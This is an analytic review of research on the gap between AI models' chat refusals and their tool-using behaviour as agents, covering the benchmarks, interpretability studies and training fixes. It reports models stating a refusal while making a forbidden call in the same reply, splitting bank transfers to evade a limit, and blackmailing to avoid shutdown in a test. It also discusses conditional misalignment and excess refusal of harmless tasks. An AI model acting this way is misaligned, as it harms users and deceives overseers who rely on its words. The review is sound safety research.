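Claude leads the table largely because it seldom used tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of harmful-request runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. A run without tool calls cannot contain a forbidden one, so it counts as safe. When Cartagena and Teixeira exclude these runs, all six models fall between 11% and 24%, as the last column shows. They conclude that Claude's advantage is mostly "tool avoidance, not superior policy alignment".

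DeepSeek's results show how a model can appear safer because it avoids using its tools. The prompt encouraging tool use should have made it less safe, but its share of safe runs rose from 21% to 50%. DeepSeek also used its tools less under this prompt, for reasons the researchers could not identify. It averaged 1.8 calls per run, down from 3.4, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the share of safe runs rose only from 14% to 22%.

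However, removing every run without a tool call also removes the best responses, because a model should normally refuse a forbidden request before using any tool. A model that did so 99 times out of 100 and made a forbidden call the other time would be safe in 0% of the remaining runs. The similar scores in the last column therefore show that models usually broke a rule once they started using tools on a forbidden request, not that the six models are equally unsafe.

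Testers can't distinguish well-judged refusals from a general reluctance to use tools unless they know how often the same model calls tools when the request is harmless. Cartagena and Teixeira used their harmless scenarios to check for false alarms, which occurred in 3.8% of those runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Comparing Claude's tool use on harmless and harmful requests would better show whether its caution was selective.

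### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) included a chat condition. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched triples that put the same underlying request in a chat without tools, in a prompt with tools, and in a prompt with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the prompts are harmful, which gives 384 harmful triples. The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download. The agents were simple, with five tools each and no planning or memory, and the researchers checked the models' tool calls without executing them.

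Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Among harmful requests that a model refused in chat, it is the share whose matched tool-enabled run contains a forbidden tool call:

Δ_*m* = |{*t* ∈ *T_R* : unsafe_*m*(*t*)}| / |*T_R*|

*T_R* is the set of triples in which the model refused the chat version, *m* is the type of tool-enabled prompt (normal or with pressure), and unsafe_*m*(*t*) means the model made a forbidden call in that version of triple *t*. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. For example, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. It made forbidden calls for about 150 of those 289 when given tools and normal prompts, so its conditioned divergence is 52%.

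Because the measure covers only requests the model refused in chat, a model can't get a high score just by refusing few requests. But the score is hard to interpret without the same rate for requests the model did not refuse. The last column of the table gives that rate, calculated from the study's published figures for normal tool prompts.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call, if refused in chat | Forbidden call, if not refused in chat |
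|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made forbidden calls less often on requests it had refused in chat. Llama's rate was about half as high for those requests, but Qwen's fell only from 62% to 52%, so Qwen's refusals in chat were a weak predictor of what it would do as an agent. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, so a tester with only the chat results could not have told the two models apart.

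Conditioned divergence and GAP measure different failures. Conditioned divergence compares two separate runs, and the model may comply openly in the one with tools. GAP requires the refusal and the forbidden call to occur in the same run. A model that refuses every request in chat but openly complies when it has tools could therefore have a conditioned divergence of 100% and a GAP rate of zero. A company that approves an agent based on a chat test should worry about conditioned divergence, while one that monitors an agent by reading its replies should worry about GAP.

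Both failures occurred in some runs. When a user asked Gemma to retrieve a patient's record without an access request, the model wrote that it could not do this and asked for a patient number. In the same reply, it made up a number and called the tool with the option for protected health information switched on.

The safety prompt reduced conditioned divergence in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Added pressure from the user raised divergence in Qwen and Mistral, left it unchanged in Llama and Command R, and slightly lowered it in Gemma. Ordinary prompts with tools had produced most of the gap before any pressure was added.

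Command R's low figure needs the same caution as Claude's in the previous study. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. Gupta and colleagues did measure tool use on harmless requests, where Command R called a tool 40% of the time and Llama 83%. Command R therefore made few tool calls in general, but it still made far fewer when the request was harmful.

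The tools may not account for the whole gap. Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts never mention tools, while their tool-enabled prompts ask for particular tools by name, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this wording from the effect of having tools. Naming a tool may make the model more likely to call it. Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named a tool with requests that only described a goal, and found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2, of 10 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring, although they tested different, mostly larger models.

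Some chat refusals may also have had little to do with safety. A chatbot with no access to student records can decline to send one because it can't, and that reason no longer applies once it has a tool for doing so.

The figures for Llama are also uncertain. It made forbidden calls for 29% of all harmful requests in the main comparison. The rate was 45% to 61% in the baseline runs of the paper's later experiments on the model's internal signals, which used subsets of the harmful tool prompts. The other four models' rates varied much less.

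### A limit on bank transfers

A system can also break a rule when nobody has asked for anything malicious. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums to get around it. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on ordinary requests, some complicated by ambiguity, arithmetic, claims of authority or an emergency. They ran each request in three settings, for a total of 1,500 runs: a chat without tools, an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and an agent whose forbidden transfers the bank blocked.

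One request was for a $2,000 transfer. It stated the limit and called the transfer an internal correction. In chat, the model said it could not make the transfer because the amount exceeded the limit. As an agent with no blocking, it said it would use two transactions and then sent $1,000 in each, which broke the ban on splitting. As an agent with blocking, it tried to send the full $2,000 in one transfer, and the bank stopped it.

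With tools, Llama violated the policy in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request, and Mistral in 0% to 76%. Both models violated it most often on the ambiguous requests, which describe a transfer as something like an internal adjustment. Yu and colleagues compare these rates with zero in chat and conclude that access to tools causes the violations.

The violation rate in chat is zero by definition, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. It is fairer to compare a model's actions with how often it recommends a forbidden transfer in chat. Llama never recommended one, so its words and actions do differ. Mistral did so in 2% of the requests that claimed authority, 18% of those that required arithmetic and 18% of the emergencies. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports perfect compliance in chat for both models. Mistral also violated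 the policy in 18% of the emergencies when it had tools, so there was no gap between its words and actions in those cases.

The study's figures for attempted and completed violations are also doubtful. For requests that require arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases with blocking and completed one in 41% without it. They infer that blocking can hide many unsafe attempts. But violations go through when there is no blocking, so it is unclear why the completion rate without blocking is only half the attempt rate with it.

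The denominator may explain the difference. The paper reports 100 runs, but its design has 50 for each type of request in each setting. If 41 of the 50 agents committed a violation in each setting, there would be 82 violations in 100 runs, and 41 of them would have been completed. Dividing the completed violations by 100 gives 41%, but dividing them by the 50 runs in which they were possible gives 82%, which would make the two rates the same.

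In the $2,000 example, the model's first call should have been the same with and without blocking. Yu and colleagues used settings meant to remove randomness, they report that the model received identical observations in both cases, and the bank had not yet blocked anything. But the first call was for $1,000 in one case and $2,000 in the other. Llama's results support the view that an agent can break a rule it respects in chat, but the exact rates need replication.

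Cartagena and Teixeira offer better evidence that blocking can hide unsafe behaviour. When their system blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool output, the share of runs that revealed such data to the user fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. They detected no change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though they could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. A tester who counted only leaks would have credited the models with safety that came from the blocking.

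### Keeping the request the same

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the text of each harmful task identical while they changed the instructions and tools around it. They used tasks from AgentHarm, excluding those that hint at a particular tool. All eight open models refused less often when they had the relevant tools and an instruction to act than they did in a plain chat. The drop was smallest for Gemma-4-12B, from 94% to 78%, and largest for Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%.

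The researchers also tested a condition that Yu and colleagues did not, in which the model can see the tools but is told to answer in words. Refusal rates fell even in this condition, by 6 to 55 percentage points depending on the model and the instructions. An agent-style system prompt without tools made little consistent difference.

This seems to conflict with the dummy-tool test by Kumar and colleagues, in which tools alone hardly affected refusals. But the two groups tested different models, and Rodríguez and colleagues supplied the exact tools that each harmful task required. They also changed the scoring method when they added the tools. Without tools, a second language model judged the replies. With tools, the researchers checked whether the model called one of the relevant functions. This change may account for part of the drop in refusals at that step. It can't explain the further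 drop when the researchers told the models to act, because the scoring stayed the same. At that step, the refusal rate of Qwen3-32B fell from 73% to 30%, measured from the stricter of the two conditions with visible tools.

Two other studies found similar results. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the requests and the underlying model the same and found that adding an agent role, tool-use instructions and tool descriptions lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 58% to 3%. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that open models given plain harmful requests could refuse in text while also calling a tool, even when tool use was optional. The mismatch that Cartagena and Teixeira reported therefore does not depend on jailbreaks or on forcing a model to use its tools.

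### How small the gap can be

A better scaffold can raise refusals without changing the model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with and without MOSAIC, a method that makes an agent reason about safety in a separate step and lets it choose refusal as an action. Neither model refused any harmful task without MOSAIC, but both refused more than 90% with it and still completed most harmless tasks (93% for GPT-4o and 99% for GPT-5). The initial refusal rate of zero may exaggerate the original problem, since an agent without a refusal action has fewer ways to register a refusal. GPT-4o's harm score without MOSAIC was only 0.31, which suggests it left much of the harmful work undone. MOSAIC reduced the score to 0.07.

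Small gaps also appeared without a special scaffold. With the safety prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden call in 1.0% of the runs where it refused in text, and Gemma 3 27B did so for 3% of the requests it had refused in chat. Giving a model tools therefore does not always produce a large gap.

The rates also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested in February 2026, and developers change how they train refusals, as Anthropic did when it added tools to its harmlessness training. Newer models may do considerably better, or may use tools more readily and do worse. If the insurer built its assistant on a newer model, neither the 79.3% measured for GPT-5.2 nor the 1.0% for Claude would be a sound estimate of how often the assistant will refuse in its reply and make the forbidden call anyway.

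## Why a refusal learned in conversation may not govern actions

A model can refuse a request in conversation and carry out the same request with tools, even though its weights are the same in both settings. The insurer's engineers argue that what the assistant learned about harmful requests is in its weights, which did not change between March and September, but this does not show that it will still refuse those requests when it has tools. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true of the same model. Some concern how developers train models, one concerns what happens inside a model before it responds, and one concerns the requests themselves.

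### Safety training that consisted of conversations

Developers long rewarded refusals mainly in conversations, so a model may never have learned what to do with a harmful request when it can call a tool. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) blame this gap in training for the low refusal rates of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on AgentHarm, where they refused only 18% and 9% of tasks, respectively. Both models refused roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which ask for information. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86% of the AgentHarm tasks, so the problem does not affect every model equally.

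Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had better evidence, because they could change the training and measure the result. They wanted to know why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Either the safety training or the training for other skills might have rewarded bad behaviour by accident. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so the model fell back in unfamiliar situations on what it had learned in pre-training, including stories about badly behaved AIs. They favour this last explanation, partly because behaviour on these tests kept improving during later reinforcement learning.

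Models improved faster on tests of blackmail and sabotage when their chat-based safety training included unused tools and more varied system prompts. The effect was small but significant. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed.

Other results from the same work are evidence against a simple divide between chat and tool use. One dataset contained only conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of it reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests about as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble those tests. Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. Training on conversations can therefore improve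 behaviour when the model acts, at least when the training includes reasons as well as the right answers. The tests measured blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

### A weaker refusal signal

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction in which the points for one kind of input differ from those for another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. Chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction from the models' activations, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

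Gupta and colleagues looked for this direction in the five open models whose chat refusals they had compared with their tool calls. They measured the refusal signal, which is how far a model's activations lie along this direction just before it begins to respond. For the same harmful requests, the signal was lower on average with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and barely changed in Llama.

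They then tested whether a low signal predicts a forbidden tool call, using a measure called AUC (area under the curve). Take one run with a forbidden call and one without, both at random. AUC is the probability that the run with the forbidden call has the lower signal:

AUC = *P*(*s*_forbidden < *s*_safe)

A tie counts as half a correct ranking. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means the signal always ranks the two runs correctly. The five models scored between 0.76 and 0.86.

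A signal can predict behaviour well without causing it. To test whether the refusal signal is a cause, the researchers ran harmful requests with tools and reset the signal to its value for the matching chat request, a technique called activation patching. If tools led to forbidden calls only by lowering this signal, resetting it should restore the behaviour seen in chat, and the signal would fully mediate the effect. If resetting it prevents only some of the calls that chat behaviour would rule out, the signal is a partial mediator and something else also contributes.

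| Model | Average signal with tools | AUC | Forbidden calls prevented by patching | Prevented because the model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Lower | 0.81 | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | Lower | 0.76 | 20% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | Lower | 0.77 | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Lower | 0.79 | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No clear change | 0.86 | 13% | 9% |

The last two columns are shares of each model's original forbidden calls. In most of the prevented cases, the model stopped calling tools. When a patched model did call a tool, the call was still forbidden 80% to 96% of the time. The signal therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

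Gemma's 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from few runs, since only 13% contained a forbidden call to begin with. Adding the direction to Gemma's activations on harmless chat requests also caused almost no refusals, so the patch may have disrupted its tool use without restoring a refusal. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful requests more often, the opposite of what the 2024 study would lead us to expect.

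For other models, the percentages may understate the signal's role because they cover all forbidden calls, including those for requests that the model had not refused in chat. Such requests accounted for about two thirds of Mistral's forbidden calls in the main comparison. Resetting the signal to its chat level was unlikely to prevent those calls, because that level had not produced a refusal in chat. Some of the drop in the signal may come from the different wording of the tool prompts.

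So far, strengthening the signal has not been a practical fix, because no setting removed nearly all forbidden calls without serious side effects. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all of them also removed 87% to 90% of tool calls on harmless requests. A weaker setting reduced Mistral's forbidden calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing its harmless tool use.

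One reason patching recovers so little may be that refusal does not depend on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that their directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds were more like one another than like refusals of tasks the model could not do. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. On their account, a model can still recognise a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A model with tools could likewise recognise harm without refusing, although their experiments concerned jailbreaks.

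The signal also depends on more than whether tools are present. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models harmful tasks, either immediately or after up to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. Every model acted safely more often after the ordinary tasks, and its activations moved towards those typical of safe runs. If the problem were simply that safety training didn't cover tool use, the models should have acted safely less often after those tasks, since a long record of tool calls looks less like a chat than a first message does.

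### Later training for agentic tasks

Developers often train a finished chat model further so that it works better as an agent. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested how this affects refusals. They trained three open models on harmless examples of web browsing or of writing and running code, and two commercial models on code only. They gave each model harmful tasks in the same field before and after training.

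| Model and field | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
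| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training on harmless ones. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety that accompanies greater skill, but refusals did not fall everywhere. Of the 63 harmful tasks in the web test, Qwen refused eight after training, up from two, yet it completed 36, up from nine. It had become much better at using websites, which outweighed the additional refusals.

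Llama completed more harmful web tasks after training both because it was more skilled and because it refused less. Before training, it refused 20 of the 63 tasks and completed 15 of the other 43. Afterwards, it refused five and completed 39 of the other 58. If it had still refused 20 tasks but completed the rest at its new rate, it would have completed about 29. By this estimate, better skills account for 14 of the 24 additional tasks completed, and fewer refusals account for the other ten. This assumes that the model completed none of the tasks it refused.

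Hahm and colleagues traced the lost refusals to the first words of the response. Before the training, every one of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probability to opening words that start the task. A simple classifier trained on the agents' activations still flagged phrases such as "hacking tools" in requests that the agents went on to carry out, so some knowledge of harm survived. This fits the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

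Agentic training does not always weaken safety. According to the summary in *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut (2026) found that the effects of safety training in agents persisted through later training for helpfulness. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning. However, that training targeted harmlessness, whereas Hahm's examples contained no harmful requests to refuse.

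General safety tests may also miss the damage. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on several sets of agentic data, some of them harmless. All the models' scores fell by similar amounts on four general benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and toxic language, but the models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. The general scores therefore could not show which models were worse.

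This explanation applies most directly when somebody trains a model further after its safety test. The insurer's assistant had the same weights in March and September, so further training cannot have caused any difference between those months. But its supplier may have trained it for agentic work before March, and that training could have weakened its refusals of actions more than its refusals in chat.

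### Good behaviour that depends on context

Safety training may also change behaviour only in contexts like those it used. If a model has learned to behave badly, training it on conversations could then hide the bad behaviour without removing it in other settings. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

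The researchers started from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly in unrelated areas. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly.

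Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. A tester who saw only these results would have approved both models. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rates on the same questions rose to 25% and 43%.

Adding the conversations afterwards worked better. The researchers first trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The chat training removed most of the problem even with the coding prompt, where it was worst. Misaligned answers with that prompt fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without it, and the original model gave no misaligned answers.

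The models in the study answered questions without using tools or taking actions. The study shows that a model can behave well in ordinary chat and badly when the format changes, but not that developers' usual training produces such a model. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found context-dependent misalignment in a model after RLHF, which is closer to how developers train commercial models.

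Training on agentic scenarios can have the same weakness. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was therefore a poor guide to its behavior in other situations.

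### Harmful requests that look like routine work

A chatbot can often judge a request by its content. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are dangerous whoever asks for them. But an action such as "send the claims file to this address" may be routine or a serious breach, depending on who owns the address and what the user has permission to do. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm in an agent's action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted, and that the text the model sees does not contain this information. If so, refusal training cannot teach the model to recognise such harm from the request alone.

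An agent can also lose track of a request's harmful intent as it works. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle images as well as text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. The study attributes this to two causes. The original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and the model concentrates on reporting what the tools found in the image instead of deciding whether to answer. Repeating the request and the image just before the final response restored some of the refusals.

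This cannot explain the whole gap. In the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, refusals fell when the models had tools and an instruction to act, even though the wording of the harmful request did not change. Many AgentHarm tasks are also openly malicious, and some models still carry them out. Yu and colleagues suggest that simply having a tool available may make a model more willing to break a rule, even if it understands the rule equally well. Their bank experiment is compatible with this but does not rule out the other explanations.

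### Whether safety training for agents can close the gap

If the gap exists mainly because models lack the relevant training, developers can add that training, and the gap may be a temporary defect of models built for chat. The results so far support part of this objection.

To produce training data, Zhang and colleagues wrote a few sequences of actions that might serve a harmful purpose, such as a search followed by a download. A language model proposed many more, and the researchers removed the illogical or impractical ones, leaving 240. A language model then turned the sequences into harmful requests and harmless ones that used the same actions. The training examples paired the harmful requests with refusals and the harmless ones with complete series of tool calls. The researchers tested three small open models on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and their 176 harmless counterparts.

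| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

The training closed much of the gap for openly malicious tasks. Instructing the models to refuse harmful requests did much less, and it had almost no effect on Ministral. AgentHarm has its own simulated tools, so the training result is also some evidence that the refusals carry over to tools outside the training data.

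The rarer harmful requests are, the more extra harmless requests the training makes Functionary refuse for each extra harmful one. Suppose Functionary receives 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. At the measured rates, the training raises the number of harmful requests it refuses from about five to about nine, and the number of harmless ones from about 60 to about 1,250. The increase in harmless refusals would probably be smaller in practice, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are deliberately similar to its harmful ones and most office work is not. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out that common tests of excessive refusal cover only replies to prompts, not whether an agent carries out tool use that the user has authorised.

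Simpler methods of making agents refuse harmful tasks can also make them fail more harmless ones. When Hahm and colleagues forced a Llama web agent to begin every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%. They then used another language model to search for better opening sentences. These raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for code agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points on average.

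Some newer methods train the agent's decisions as well as its words. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews work by Sha and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to teach agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. MOSAIC, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trains a model to check its plan before it acts. On benchmarks outside the training data, it reduced harmful behaviour in three open models by up to 50% and kept or improved their performance on harmless tasks. The training did generalise, but half of the harmful behaviour remained even in the best case.

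*Beyond Task Completion* also points out that most of these studies used tools whose names and inputs make the action explicit, such as a function for sending email. An agent that operates a computer through its screen may only click a button, and whether that click is harmful depends on what the screen shows. The training's success with named functions is therefore weak evidence that it would work for that kind of agent.

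Training a model on general principles may improve its behaviour in more settings than training it on examples of particular tools. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual safety training, and report a substantial reduction in agentic misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs. Neither method required examples of every tool the agent might later use.

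*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that training agents to refuse teaches them surface patterns, damages their ability to complete multi-step tasks and still leaves them open to attack. It concludes that developers cannot build safe action into a model's weights and should instead limit the model's permissions from outside. That conclusion is too strong for openly malicious requests, which Zhang and colleagues' models learned to refuse in most cases. It is more convincing when an action's harm depends on whether it was permitted. The insurer could give its assistant the missing information by listing which addresses may receive claims files, but a mail server that blocks every other address would enforce the limit even when the model gets it wrong.

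## Changes of scaffold, modality, language and conversation length

The insurer's September agent differs from its March chatbot in more than its tools. It also works in a loop, sees images of web pages, reads mail from strangers and stays on one job for much longer. Researchers can measure how much such changes matter by giving the same model the same harmful requests and changing only one part of the setting.

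With commercial models, it is hard to tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from the provider's input filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and the provider's input filter stopped another 794 prompts, including 517 harmless ones. About half of what a tester might count as the model's refusals therefore came from the filter. Input filters stopped no prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. If a company moves an assistant to a service without such a filter, the assistant's refusal rate could fall even though the model is the same.

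### Building a web agent one component at a time

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned a chatbot into a web agent in stages and measured its refusals at each stage. They used GPT-4o throughout, with components from OpenHands, an open scaffold. In each configuration, they tried ten harmful requests three times each, for a total of 30 runs. The full agent worked on the imitation websites that Kumar and colleagues built.

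The first component put the user's goal into the system prompt. The second gave the model a list of possible browser actions and had it choose from them step by step. The third was a running record of the agent's past actions and what the browser showed.

| Configuration | Runs with a clear refusal |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% |
| With the goal in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| With actions chosen step by step as well | 73.3% |
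| With the running record as well (the full agent) | 53.3% |

The researchers sorted the runs, mostly by hand, into five levels:

1. Clear denial: the model refuses and stops.
2. Soft denial: it refuses at some point but takes at least one action.
3. Non-denial: it never refuses.
4. Harmful plan: it never refuses and produces a workable plan for the harmful task.
5. Harmful action: it also completes the task.

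Levels four and five are subsets of level three, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. In its main comparison, the study reports that the chatbot followed 0% of the malicious requests and the agent followed 46.6%. The agent's figure counts the 14 of 30 runs in which it did not refuse. It completed the harmful task in ten of those runs, or 33.3% of all 30. In the other four, it did not produce a workable plan.

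The size of each drop in the table depends on which other components are present. When the goal appeared only in the user's message, GPT-4o refused every time, with or without the list of actions. When the goal was in the system prompt, adding the list lowered clear refusals by 20 percentage points. The insurer's engineers could therefore test each new component separately, see little change, and still end up with a less safe agent when they combine them.

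The experiment is also small. The first drop in the table is two runs out of 30, which could easily be chance, though chance is a much less plausible explanation for the full difference of 14 runs. Even 30 independent runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and these runs are not independent because they include three attempts at each request.

When Chiang and colleagues sent the agent to real websites, clear refusals fell to 10%, but it completed only one harmful task in 30 runs. They suggest that real pages were too complex for the agent to navigate. A tester would therefore judge the agent more dangerous on real websites by its refusals alone, but less dangerous by completed harm alone. Testing on the live internet also has risks. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations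 that give models internet access after incidents in its own testing.

Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-4o. In pilot tests, the model operated programs through a graphical interface and did things such as keeping accounts for a criminal gang. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misuse were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results. These findings support the direction of Chiang's result in current systems, but without rates they are little help in estimating the size of the gap.

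### The same request as text, image and speech

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench as typed text, an image of the words, a video of the words and synthetic speech. They tested two small open models that accept all four formats, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6, and used another language model to identify refusals.

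The models refused about 97% of requests presented entirely in one form. When the researchers split each request between two forms, such as text and an image, the refusal rate fell to about 75% for Qwen and 50% for MiniCPM.

A possible explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared Qwen's activations for harmful and harmless requests. For image, speech and video requests, the difference was 85% to 101% as large as for text and pointed in nearly the same direction. For divided requests, it was only 45% to 72% as large. Gupta and colleagues also found that the refusal signal they measured weakened in most of their models when they added tools.

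However, the divided requests differ from the others both in mixing media and in splitting the harmful meaning between two pieces, neither of which is necessarily alarming by itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixing of media. Testing text-only requests divided in the same way would show how much of the drop comes from the division alone.

Each image behind the 97% figure was also just a slide with black words on a white background, so the figure shows only that the models could read a harmful request and still refuse it. Qwen's activations for generated pictures of the same subjects were much less like those for text, so the result may not extend to photographs. The divided requests are probably a better comparison for the insurer, because its agent will often receive a typed instruction together with an image of a web page.

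Speech also varies in ways that text does not. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured how often audio models refuse harmless requests that seem harmful, varying the voice but not the words. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of these requests in a neutral voice and 44.5% in a happy one, while Gemini 2.5 refused 65.8% in a neutral voice and 68.5% in a happy one. Faster speech increased refusals in Gemini and reduced them in MiMo-V2-Omni. These effects are modest, but a developer could not have predicted their direction from a text test.

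Filters can carry over between media too. *OmniGuard* (2025) trained a separate model to detect unsafe content and found that it also worked on media missing from its training data. Leaving text out of the training made the model worse at judging spoken versions of written requests, which suggests that it had learned something about the content that text and speech share.

### Requests in other languages

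Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models on 296 harmful requests. Each request came with the address of a web page containing material that would help with the harmful task, and the model had a tool for fetching the page. The model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help. The researchers translated the requests into six languages and left the page, the system prompt and the tool description in English.

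On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages, and every model's average was higher in the other languages. Fetching the page does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer, so the table shows each model's fetching rate multiplied by the share of its answers after fetching that were harmful. This product approximates the share of all requests that led to a harmful answer through the fetched page.

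| Model | English | Chinese | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 18% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 45% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26% | 37% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 23% | 23% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the safest of the four models in English but tied for the least safe in Igbo, a Nigerian language with much less text on the web. Someone who picked the safest model based on the English results would therefore have made a poor choice for Igbo speakers.

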